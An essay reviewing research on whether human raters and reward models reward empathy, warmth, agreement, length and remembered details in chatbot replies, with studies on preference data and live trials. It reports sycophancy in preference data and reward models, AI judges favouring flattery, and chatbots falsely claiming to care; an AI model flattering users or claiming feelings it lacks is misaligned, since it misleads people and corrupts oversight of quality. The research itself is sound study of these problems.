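*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, and only the label, human or AI, changed. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them.

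Voters on Arena know that both replies come from AI. If knowing this lowers their opinion of both replies equally, the ranking doesn't change. But if it hurts sympathetic replies more than plain ones, as Rubin's results suggest, sympathetic replies should win fewer votes on Arena than they would from people who thought a human had written them.

The label matters because some comforting sentences are false. A chatbot that writes "I understand how you feel" is at least partly claiming an experience. De Freitas and colleagues, who are sympathetic to companion apps, state that these systems cannot feel concern, yet they quote an advertisement for one app, Replika, saying that it "genuinely cares about you". *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) found that falsehoods of this kind can be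 very effective at making people feel close to an AI. Participants swapped answers to personal questions with a partner whose answers had been written in advance, so the partner never responded to what they said. The AI's answers described the lives of students it had invented. When participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real people, apparently because its answers contained more self-disclosure.

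Someone who takes comfort in believing that others care about her lacks what she values if nobody does. Defenders of AI empathy therefore concede too much when they reply, according to Wenger and colleagues, that what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted, whatever the source.

People can feel heard by an AI even when they know it wrote the response. In four studies, Wenger and colleagues let participants choose between a human and an AI response and truthfully told them the source. Participants chose the human response 57% to 62% of the time, but they felt more heard by the AI responses. The difference was 0.84 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduates had written the human responses, and about a quarter of a point when participants had described events from their own lives. Participants read AI responses only when they had chosen them, which may have raised the AI's ratings.

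Even when a response is correctly labeled as AI-written, people may still have some illusions about it. Wenger's participants thought the AI had put more effort into its responses than the humans had, and those who perceived more effort felt more heard. They may have believed the AI made this effort, or they may have answered a question that is odd to ask about an AI as if it were a person.

Being understood correctly still has value. Whether the daughter is afraid of harming her father is a matter of fact, and a reply can get it right without claiming to share the fear: "It makes sense to check before giving him anything." A rater can reward that sentence without believing anything false, but one who rewards a chatbot for caring about her probably holds a false belief.

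### What a preference label should record

Developers collect human preferences because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes a reply good. If people keep choosing the warmer of two equally accurate replies, a developer who subtracts warmth from the score has decided that people are wrong to prefer it. On this view, the labels correctly reflect what people value, and correcting for warmth introduces bias.

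The argument is strongest where the user is the best judge. The daughter knows better than any developer whether a sentence comforted her, but she is not the best judge of whether ibuprofen is safe for her father's kidneys. Her vote for B covers both, so developers who defer to her about comfort also defer to her about medical safety. They could avoid this by asking about comfort and accuracy separately, or by having someone with medical knowledge check the advice.

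Preference labels also shape a model's replies to people who didn't provide any. Some users in Luo's survey felt awkward about being comforted by a program, and others found its empathy inauthentic and felt more alone. Developers override these users' preferences if they train a model to please the majority, and everyone else's if they remove the warmth. Letting each user set the tone would override fewer people's preferences than either choice.

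Wenger's participants mostly wanted a human before they read anything, but they rated the AI higher after reading. Although the earlier preference was more reflective, it isn't clearly the one to respect, because people can also misjudge an experience before they have it. De Freitas and colleagues asked one group to imagine a week of chats with the companion, and the group predicted that each chat would lower their loneliness by 4.4 points on average. People who had the chats reported a fall of 5.9 points.

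A fairer test is whether someone would keep a preference after learning the relevant facts. If the daughter learned that B's advice could damage her father's kidneys, she would take back her vote. Learning more about kidneys would not make her regret preferring the copy of C with the kind sentence, because it gives the same advice as the original. But if the sentence claimed to share her fear, she might change her mind once she considered that an AI wrote it.

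This defence changes how to read the formula r = q + γc. If comfort is useful to the user, it belongs in q, the quality of the answer, and γ is only what raters add beyond that. Call the comfort's value v and the whole premium that raters give the kind sentence t. Then

t = v + γ

To take invented figures, if raters score an answer 0.4 higher because of the sentence (t), and the comfort it gives is worth 0.3 (v), the bias is 0.1. Evidence that people benefit from feeling heard shows only that v is greater than zero. Ruling out bias requires showing that v accounts for all of t.

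Nobody can measure v directly, but the two views predict different ratings. If raters are rewarding comfort, the premium should be large when the user is a frightened daughter and close to zero when the user is converting miles to kilometres. Raters should also judge the same advice equally accurate with and without the kind sentence, because comforting the user doesn't change how safe a drug is.

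There is some reason to think that people don't judge an answer's care and its reliability separately. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated advice as less empathic when it was labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. They also rated it as less reliable, by almost the same amount (0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations), but no harder to understand. The label may have lowered the two ratings for different reasons, since people can distrust both an AI's medical knowledge and its sympathy. But if the two impressions do rise and fall together, a kind sentence could make bad advice look safer, and the comfort it gives wouldn't excuse that.

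## The case that raters mostly reward information, length and agreement

Sceptics think raters give very little weight to kind sentences, and a kind sentence can make bad advice look safer only if raters give it some weight. Researchers have records of hundreds of thousands of raters' choices between replies, along with the replies, and sceptics argue that information, length and agreement explain those choices better than kindness does.

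### Whether preferred replies sound human

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, built a score called HumT for how human a text sounds. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, estimates how likely the text is to follow the words "He said", "She said" and "It said". The score for a text s is

HumT(s) = log [ (P(he said s) + P(she said s)) / P(it said s) ]

"Hello!" scores above zero because it comes from people more often than from things, and computer code scores below zero. To check the measure, four students read samples of text, and the samples they judged to come from a humanlike source scored higher on average.

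Cheng and colleagues then applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples from five collections of preference data. In all five, preferred replies sounded less human on average than rejected ones. They also scored lower on a similar measure of warmth, which compares how well a text would suit a friend or mentor with how well it would suit a stranger or dictator. Among Arena votes, preferred replies sounded less human on average even when people had asked for life advice.

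The gap was largest in PRISM, a collection of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with more than 20 models. Preferred replies averaged 0.04 and rejected ones 0.08. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its conclusion requires this order.) Because HumT is a logarithm, the ratio between them is

e^0.04 / e^0.08 = e^(−0.04) ≈ 0.96

so the preferred replies were about 4% less human-like. This describes how the replies sounded, not how often people chose them. A 4% difference in average tone could go with a strong preference or a negligible one, depending on how widely the scores vary. Greetings were the exception. Preferred replies to them sounded 3% more human, though chance could explain that difference.

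HumT measures tone, which is only one kind of responsiveness cue. Its formula uses the reply but not the user's message, so it can't detect whether the reply responds to anything the user wrote. Reply A in the painkiller example could score low because it reads like a hospital leaflet, even though it is the most closely tailored to the father's case. HumT also covers only the first 300 characters, roughly 50 words, so it can detect a sympathetic opening but not a follow-up question at the end of a long reply or a remembered detail in its third paragraph.

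Human-sounding replies may also have lost because they were worse answers, rather than because raters disliked a human tone. Cheng and colleagues compared replies to the same prompt but did not match them for length, accuracy or model. In one of their examples, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. The losing reply, from an early Llama model, is "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the winning reply, from Claude, explains how to do it. Another losing reply includes a claim to be 30 years old, and a third responds to a question about legalising cannabis with nostalgia about Colorado.

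Two of the five collections don't record people's judgments of chatbots. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, and Stanford Human Preferences consists of pairs of Reddit comments written by people, with the more upvoted comment counted as the preferred one. But the pattern also appears in the three collections where people did judge chatbots: PRISM, Arena votes, and HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic released in 2022. The mislabelling of the other two collections therefore weakens the result only a little.

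Cheng and colleagues also retrained a small Llama model on 500 pairs in which the preferred reply sounded less human, then asked people online to compare its replies with the original model's. They used 500 prompts on which the retrained model sounded clearly less human, and three people judged each pair of replies. The retrained model won on 40% of the prompts and the original on 36%, with no winner on the rest.

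Chance could easily produce that gap. The percentages amount to about 200 wins against 180, so the retrained model's true share of the decided contests could be anywhere from 48% to 58%. In Bradley–Terry terms, a human-like tone would add between −0.3 and +0.1 to a reply's score. The experiment doesn't show that people dislike a human tone, but it is evidence that they don't reward it heavily. However, the retrained model had learned from replies that people preferred for many reasons, so its answers may have been better in other ways, which could have hidden a preference for the original model's warmth.

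The raters' comments show they noticed the difference. Some chose the original model because it was "friendly" or "personable", while others found it wordy. When a parent asked how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, the original model began by expressing sorrow, and the retrained one began by acknowledging how hard it is to tell a child. One rater preferred the second reply and objected to "the AI implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things" in the first. This is what one would expect if a false claim to feelings makes sympathy less comforting.

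Many of the original model's friendly openings, such as "What a great question!", would fit any question, so they are weak evidence of attention to a particular user. Raters didn't want the opposite extreme either. When Cheng and colleagues simply instructed a model to sound less human, people found the replies "mechanical" or "robotic" and liked them less.

### Which features predict people's choices

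To compare tone with its rivals, researchers have to estimate the effects of many features at once. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from the part of HH-RLHF that concerns helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, recording +1 if reply A had more of a feature, −1 if it had less and 0 if they were equal. They then fitted this model:

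P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is one of GPT-4's comparisons and each α is the weight of that feature in people's choices. This is a Bradley–Terry model with 23 cues instead of one, so each α corresponds to γ. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, compared with about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

No single feature made a large difference. A reply that had more of one feature than its rival and was equal on all the others won at most about 56% of the time, which corresponds to an α of 0.24. Sharma and colleagues show the separate effects in a chart, which puts the features most relevant here in this order:

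| Position among 23 | Feature | What GPT-4 looked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches the user's beliefs | Agreement with preferences, biases and beliefs that the user stated or implied |
| 2 | Authoritative | A confident, commanding or forceful manner |
| 3 | Empathetic | Signs that the assistant understands the user's emotional state |
| 4 | Relevant | Relevance to the query |
| 5 | Truthful | Objective correctness |
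| 8 | Matches the user's style | Similar detail, word choice and structure |
| 13 | Informative | Useful, relevant and interesting information |
| 16 | Friendly | Friendliness |
| 20 | Polite | Politeness |

Agreement ranks first, as sceptics would expect. But empathy ranks third, just ahead of relevance and truthfulness, even though the model holds agreement and information equal. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that responsiveness cues add little once other features are equal. The definition of empathy is also close to the "understanding" part of perceived responsiveness. Friendliness and politeness matter much less. Raters seem to have rewarded replies that showed they understood the user's feelings more than replies that were merely pleasant, which may be why raters showed no added preference for replies that scored higher on HumT, a measure of tone.

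The top feature is also hard to separate from responsiveness. GPT-4 judged whether a response agreed with the user's preferences as well as their beliefs. If a user mentions that she is vegetarian, a recipe without meat matches her preferences better than one with chicken, but few people would call that sycophancy. Raters who seem to reward agreement may sometimes be rewarding attention to what the user said.

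The chart also gives little support to the idea that raters mostly reward information, which ranks only thirteenth of the 23 features. Length was not among the features, but concision was, and it ranked near the bottom. The exact order is uncertain. When Sharma and colleagues left out some of the data or some of the features, matching the user's beliefs always stayed near the top, but authoritativeness sometimes overtook it. GPT-4 also made all the comparisons, so a reply counted as empathetic if GPT-4 labelled it that way, whether or not the rater felt understood.

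The evidence that raters reward information and length is stronger on Arena, where LMSYS found that length mattered more than any formatting feature. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, applied a method like Sharma's to about 5,200 votes from a collection of Arena conversations released in 2023. They measured length by counting words, had GPT-4 Turbo rate the replies on 28 other features, and analysed each kind of conversation separately.

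| Conversation | What voters favoured most | What voters favoured least |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Rich information, length, good formatting | Harmlessness, admitting limits, having fewer minor errors |
| Chat and value judgments | Length, friendliness, having fewer severe errors | Politeness, correcting the user's mistakes, admitting limits |
| User states an opinion | Support for the opinion, rich information, good formatting | Harmlessness, having fewer minor errors, admitting limits |

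Voters were also tolerant of errors. With other features equal, the reply with fewer severe errors won 63% of the time, but the one with fewer moderate errors won only 52%, and the one with fewer minor errors 49%. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs, the figures were 76%, 58% and 50%. Sceptics can take this as a sign that voters look for a full answer and don't check it closely. But it also means that even a weak cue can do harm. Having more moderate errors than the other reply lowers a reply's Bradley–Terry score by only about 0.1, so a slight preference for kindness could cancel the effect.

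Signs of attention did matter in some of these conversations. In chat and value judgments, friendliness ranked above having fewer severe errors. When a user's request was unclear, helping to clarify what the user meant ranked second only to relevance, though clarification is useful as well as a cue of responsiveness.

The study had little chance of detecting an effect of empathy. Only 121 of the sampled prompts, about 2%, expressed any feelings, and Li and colleagues excluded multi-turn conversations, so no reply could refer to an earlier exchange. The importance of information and length may therefore reflect what people typed into Arena in 2023 as much as how they judge replies, since someone who asks for a summary or a piece of code has little need to feel understood.

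The age of the data also matters because Arena voters in 2023 often had to choose between a reply that answered the question and one that did not. With today's leading models, both replies usually answer it, and in the Bradley–Terry model a cue changes the most votes when the replies are otherwise equal. Suppose a kind opening adds 0.4 to a reply's score (an invented figure). If the reply would otherwise score 2 below its rival, the opening raises its chance of winning from 12% to 17%. If the two would otherwise score the same, the opening raises that chance from 50% to 60%. The cue's effect would therefore appear to double as models became more alike, even if raters' tastes had not changed.

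### How confidence can hide errors

Authoritativeness, second in Sharma's chart, can also lead raters to choose a bad answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to check 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. AI models had written most of the texts. A separate group scored the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

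Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then checked a sample of the outputs for factual errors themselves. Compared with these checks, crowdworkers missed errors, especially in assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when they contained fewer. Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, though this may partly be because good answers sound more assertive.

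So if the daughter chooses Reply B over the more cautious Reply C, she may have chosen it for its confidence rather than its kind opening. In that case, researchers who compared only those two replies would wrongly attribute her choice to the kindness.

However, Hosking and colleagues also found that raters have trouble judging different qualities separately. When crowdworkers saw texts that answered a different request from the one on the screen, they correctly marked them as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. If irrelevance can make a text seem less accurate, kindness might make it seem more accurate. The study's tasks were unlikely to reveal such an effect because they involved texts such as product descriptions, which few people read for comfort. One of the ten error types was behaving like a person, for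 example by giving opinions, but it was too rare for the study to detect any effect on the scores.

### How much people reward agreement

Agreement has the most recent evidence of the features sceptics propose. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study published in October, separated warranted agreement with a user's claim from unwarranted agreement. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash grade about 42,000 examples in which the user made a claim. Gemini placed each reply on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what the user said, and judged whether the claim was valid. In a separate check on 299 replies, its judgment of whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

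The examples came from HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment. Community Alignment is a newer dataset in which people from five countries compare four replies at a time. The last column below excludes pairs in which both replies agreed equally.

| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less | Win rate of the more agreeable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
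| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

People in the two older collections moderately favoured agreement, while those in Community Alignment hardly favoured it at all. Much of the preference was also reasonable, because it was often strong when the user was right. In Arena, the preferred reply alone agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of pairs, and the rejected reply alone did so in 8.8%. The difference was larger for strongly challenging a valid claim, at 2.2% for preferred replies and 6.3% for rejected ones. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be annoyance at being wrongly corrected.

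The exceptions are worrying, though. When Arena users made an invalid claim about a moral question or another person, the replies they preferred were more agreeable than the ones they rejected by 23.4 percentage points. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena users were judging replies to their own claims, which may make them keener to hear that they are right. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so only an experiment that varies who gives the rating could establish whether this explains the gap.

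Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not measure warmth, which is hard to separate from agreement in practice. "You're right to be worried" both agrees with the daughter and acknowledges her fear. Analysts will underestimate how much people value feeling understood if they count that sentence as agreement, and overestimate it if they count the sentence as empathy.

Raters sometimes have to choose between a reply that agrees and one that informs. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space. Crowdworkers without internet access then compared two replies, a persuasive one that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves,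 so they had no personal stake in being told they were right.

The same experiment included a reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When the correction was a bare denial, this model preferred the agreeable reply for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually preferred the correction, though for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeable reply 45% of the time. The explanation helped, which fits the sceptics' view that raters reward information, but perhaps partly because it made the correction longer.

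### Changing one feature at a time

A statistical model can control only for features that someone measured. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025; presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues avoided this problem by creating pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a reply to add a feature, such as flattery, then rewrote that version to remove it. People compared the two rewrites, rather than the flattering one with the original, so that any accidental effects of rewriting would be present in both.

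Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, using 100 pairs for each, with three people judging every pair. The sycophantic version of one plain reply about the benefits of exercise includes "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and praise for the user's "insightful question". This is close to the test of adding a kind sentence to Reply C.

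People chose the sycophantic version only about half the time, which suggests that the flattery had no effect, but 100 pairs are too few to rule out any of the effects in Sharma's chart. The true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, which corresponds to a γ between about −0.4 and +0.4. The flattery was also heavy-handed and addressed to an imaginary user whose opinion a language model had written. Raters might respond differently to subtler attention directed at them, which live trials could test.

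AI judges chose quite differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the sycophantic replies roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data. These favored sycophancy less than people did, but they greatly overvalued jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a strong reward model's. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

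The training data was part of the reason. When only one of two replies used a list, people had chosen that reply 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Good answers often contain lists or technical terms, and a reward model can learn to reward those features instead of the quality of the answer. It could overvalue kind openings in the same way if helpful replies in its training data often began with them, even if no rater cared about the openings.

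To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues created extra training examples. They took pairs in which neither reply had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected reply, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other reply. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because it improved a lot on vagueness and jargon, while its performance on a standard test of reward models barely changed.

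However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not overvalued either feature, and the extra examples lowered their scores for it further. Similarly, a developer who assumed that raters overvalue kind sentences and trained a reward model to penalise them could end up with a model that scores kindness lower than people do.

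## Whether live users rate an attentive model higher

Several trials have tested how people respond to attention directed at themselves. Participants talked with a chatbot that remembered them, tried to befriend them or made them wait, and then rated it.

### Personalisation that people notice but don't reward

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic, such as planning a difficult talk with someone. Beforehand, everyone filled in a long questionnaire about their life, values and habits. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version started afresh every day. The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier sessions. The survey version received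 a profile that an AI model had written from the person's questionnaire.

Participants noticed the personalisation. On four seven-point questions, such as whether the assistant seemed to know them well, the memory group averaged 0.80 points higher than the control group, and the survey group 0.94 points higher (d = 0.67 and 0.79, where d is the difference measured in standard deviations). But neither group found the chatbot more competent, useful or friendly than the control group did, or felt closer to it. Average closeness, on a seven-point picture scale, was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the survey group. All three groups warmed to the chatbot over the week at about the same rate.

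These results make a large effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one. Given the standard errors for closeness, the survey version could score up to a third of a point higher than the control. With a gap that large, and if ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the survey version would be higher than one of the control about 55% of the time. The largest single effect that Sharma and colleagues found in preference data was only slightly bigger, at about 56%.

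Each participant also used only one version, so people without the memory version couldn't compare it with their own. Someone who supplies a preference label sees two replies and can notice that one is more attentive. A null result in separate ratings is therefore weaker evidence about preference labels than it first appears.

The trial also tested the use of memory much more than its display. The model was instructed to recommend the library as a quiet place to study without adding that the user likes quiet places, and not to state directly that it had a summary of past conversations. People sensed that the advice fitted them but rarely saw the chatbot point out that it had tailored it.

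After the first session, users of the personalised versions were less inclined to say they would act on the chatbot's advice. Their ratings on this question were lower by 0.34 points for the memory version and 0.39 for the survey version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. That could explain the survey group's answers, but the memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on that first day.

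A likelier cause, which the researchers raise in a footnote, is that the personalised versions had different instructions from the start. One instruction told the model to match the user's tone and avoid escalating the emotion, and the control version had no such instruction. The survey group later partly caught up. The difference in instructions also weakens the null results, because it could have made the advice less appealing and cancelled out a benefit from personalisation.

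Memory may have affected what people did more than how they rated the chatbot. After the last session, participants listed uses for a paperclip to earn a small bonus and could draw on 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Half were possible, such as resetting a router, and half were meant to be impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. On average, the memory group adopted 0.48 more of the possible suggestions than the control group (p = 0.027), but not significantly more of the impossible ones.

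That comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the many other comparisons they made. They had also prepared the suggestions in advance, so the advice did not come from the chatbot that people had spent the week with. If the result holds up, memory makes people somewhat more willing to accept suggestions but no worse at spotting bad ones, and a satisfaction score would not show this change.

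### References that people can see

An older experiment came closer to testing display alone. In *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023) had 169 people, mostly in their early twenties, tell a scripted chatbot about their flossing habits once a week for three weeks. One version of the chatbot mentioned earlier discussions only in general terms, another quoted the user's words from the previous week, such as "My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss", and a third paraphrased them.

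In the final week, people rated both the quoting and the paraphrasing versions as more engaged and more intelligent than the plain one. They also rated the paraphrasing version as more competent. But they were no more eager to continue with either, and they didn't write longer answers. Quoting also made people more concerned that the chatbot was collecting too much personal information, although people given that version still tended to disagree that this worried them, perhaps because flossing is not a very sensitive subject.

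People overrated this chatbot's abilities because it recalled what they had said. Recall can reasonably be taken as a sign of a capable chatbot, but this software either repeated their words or sorted each answer into a category and inserted a paraphrase that the researchers had written for it. So showing people that a chatbot remembers their answers can improve their opinion of its abilities while its advice stays much the same. Their wish to continue didn't change, which resembles Huh's emoji result, where people noticed a sign of attention without liking the sender much more.

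Cox and colleagues may have found an effect where Akbulut and colleagues did not because the references in the Cox study were explicit. The rest of the conversation may also matter. A scripted chatbot shows few other signs of listening, so a reference to last week stands out. A modern language model already responds to nearly everything the user writes, so one more remembered detail adds less.

### A diary with seven kinds of memory

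In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) studied memory over a longer period. For four months, 40 people kept a diary by chatting with an AI companion called Luke. The researchers randomly varied Luke's memory from session to session, so the same people rated sessions with different memory settings. Users rated their satisfaction with each session from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared each rating with that user's average. After they excluded 11 users, nine of whom gave almost the same score every time, 1,270 sessions from 29 people remained.

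| What Luke could draw on | Recall accuracy | Cued memories taken up | Satisfaction (SD from user's average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of earlier sessions | 19.7% | 23.6% | +0.02 |
| Summary and most important 10% of messages | 40.4% | 25.0% | +0.05 |
| Summary and most important 50% | 65.9% | 25.0% | +0.02 |
| Summary and all messages | 70.1% | 22.2% | −0.04 |
| Summary and search of most important 10% | 40.6% | 27.8% | +0.04 |
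| Summary and search of most important 50% | 61.0% | 25.0% | −0.04 |
| Summary and search of all messages | 63.7% | 26.4% | −0.02 |

Recall accuracy is the share of factual questions about past conversations that the model answered correctly on three existing tests. The next column covers 72 real moments when a diary user referred to something from an earlier session, and gives the share of replies that showed memory of it, according to an AI judge.

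Recall more than tripled from the weakest setting to the strongest, but satisfaction barely changed. The researchers could rule out differences in satisfaction of a quarter of a standard deviation or more from the summary-only setting.

However, every setting gave Luke at least the summary, which averaged 127 words, so the experiment measured only the value of memory beyond that. The extra memory also rarely appeared in Luke's replies. With all earlier messages available, the model correctly answered 79% of direct questions about the facts behind the 72 moments, but its ordinary replies mentioned only 8% of those facts. When a user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended, the model wished her a peaceful moment and named no music, though it could list the artists when asked directly. The seven settings therefore changed what Luke could recall far more than how attentive Luke seemed.

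Users brought up a memory themselves in 48 of the rated sessions. Luke's reply took up the memory in 11 of these, and users rated those sessions 0.56 standard deviations higher than the other 37. Luke's ability to answer direct questions about the same facts was unrelated to satisfaction.

The size of this difference is very uncertain because the data cover only 48 sessions from 16 people. One method of estimating the error gives a range from 0.12 to 0.98, which excludes zero, but two more cautious tests do not rule out chance (p = 0.082 and 0.23). The researchers did not randomise whether Luke took up the memory, so a conversation that was already going well could have produced both the apt reply and the high rating. When they allowed for how specific Luke's replies were and how much the session depended on earlier ones, the estimated difference fell to 0.43 (p = 0.12).

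Even if live users rated an attentive model higher, that would not necessarily be bias. One user asked whether Luke remembered their conversation about Brittany, and Luke wrongly replied that they had never discussed it. A user who marks that reply down is judging accuracy. Someone who mentions a recommendation and gets a pleasantry back has also received a less useful answer.

But the AI judge may have given some replies credit just for displaying memory, with phrases such as "As you mentioned". When Sumida and colleagues instructed the model to mention remembered details, the judge's scores rose by 16 points even in the summary-only setting, where most of the relevant facts were missing. If users did too, part of the 0.56 reflects the appearance of memory, and the diary data can't separate that part from the value of a better answer.

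Luke sometimes mentioned earlier conversations without a cue from the user. These remarks were not linked to satisfaction overall, whether or not they were accurate, and users continued the recalled topic only 30% of the time. When Luke greeted one user by asking about a child's day, the user wrote instead about a serious fight with his wife. Another user was delighted that Luke remembered a business trip. In eight sessions Luke's remark came at a clearly bad time, for example when the user had just opened a different subject, and satisfaction averaged 0.48 standard deviations below the users' usual level. Eight sessions are too few to establish the size of the drop, but they suggest that a model can seem inattentive when it brings up a remembered detail and ignores what the user has just said.

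Reply length predicted satisfaction more strongly than any of this. Across all 1,270 sessions, satisfaction rose by about 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the length of Luke's replies, as sceptics would expect. It also rose by about 0.08 when replies contained more names of particular people, places and things. The link with length was weaker when users returned to old topics, perhaps because a long generic reply makes it more obvious that the chatbot has missed the reference.

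### How an average can hide an effect

The flat averages and the difference at cued moments don't contradict each other, because cued moments are rare. Users brought up a memory, or reacted to one, in about 1 of every 133 messages. Suppose that f is the share of sessions in which a user cues a memory, u is the increase in the share of cues that the chatbot takes up, and e is how much taking one up adds to satisfaction. The change in average satisfaction is then

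change = f × u × e

Of the rated sessions, 48 out of 1,270 had a cue, so f is 0.038. Uptake differed by at most 5.6 percentage points between Luke's settings, so u is 0.056. If the whole difference of 0.56 standard deviations is causal, the expected change in the average is

0.038 × 0.056 × 0.56 ≈ 0.001 standard deviations

Even a chatbot that took up every cue, instead of 11 in 48, would raise average satisfaction by only about 0.016 standard deviations, too little for a study of this kind to detect. The researchers estimate that they would need about 70 users to detect a difference of 0.10. The number of users needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 0.016 would take more than 2,000.

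Strong individual reactions can also cancel out in the average rating. A chatbot that brings up memories unprompted more often will please some users and interrupt others, so the average may not change.

Preference labels are subject to the same dilution. When a user asks "Do you remember what I told you about my father?", raters could strongly prefer a reply that shows the model recalls it. But such prompts would be a tiny minority in a large collection of labels, as emotional prompts were in the Arena votes that Li and colleagues analysed. An average over either collection would show little effect of memory or sympathy. To measure how much raters reward attention, analysts therefore need to look separately at the prompts that invite it.

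### Feeling remembered and opening up

The benefits of memory might also appear only after users have given their ratings. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) followed 24 students through ten daily voice conversations with an AI agent, each about five minutes long. From the second day on, the agent opened each conversation by referring to an earlier one. After each conversation, students rated their enjoyment, how natural and pleasant the conversation was, how comfortable they felt discussing personal matters, and how well the agent remembered and understood them.

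Students who felt more remembered did not enjoy the same session more, once the researchers controlled for the other ratings. How natural and pleasant the conversation felt predicted enjoyment far more strongly. But each extra point of perceived memory predicted 0.17 points more comfort with personal disclosure in the next session, and students who felt more comfortable enjoyed that session more. One student, by contrast, reported beginning to treat the sessions as speaking practice after the agent forgot the name of the student's cat.

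Enjoyment also predicted perceived memory, more strongly than perceived memory predicted enjoyment. An extra point of enjoyment one day predicted 0.34 points more perceived memory the next, although the agent's memory system had not changed. People who like a chatbot may notice its successes more and forgive its lapses. The questionnaire makes this explanation more likely, because perceived memory was the average of one item about remembering past conversations and another about feeling understood, so it measured something close to perceived responsiveness. Because every student's agent had memory, the study can't show what memory itself caused.

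Akbulut and colleagues provide some experimental support for the link with disclosure. In their transcripts, the number of personal details people shared grew faster with the memory version than with the control, though the average difference fell just short of statistical significance. The two groups rated their conversations as equally intimate, so people using the memory version may not have noticed that they were sharing more.

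### Warmth in measured doses

The trials so far varied what a chatbot knew about its users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. They set the dose by multiplying the vector by a number, λ. At λ = −1 the model was formal and distant, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it was very eager to bond.

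For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday. After each conversation, they rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. The table compares the positive-dose versions with the negative-dose versions.

| Rating | Advantage of relationship-seeking versions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| Likeable | +5.4 | 3.4 to 7.5 |
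| Helpful | +0.2 | −1.9 to 2.3 |

People also rated the relationship-seeking versions about 10 points higher on how connected and how understood they felt. They enjoyed the interaction more but did not find the answers more useful, which is evidence against the idea that warmth generally makes an answer seem better. De Freitas and colleagues did find higher performance ratings for a friendly chatbot, but they compared it with one that gave no emotional responses.

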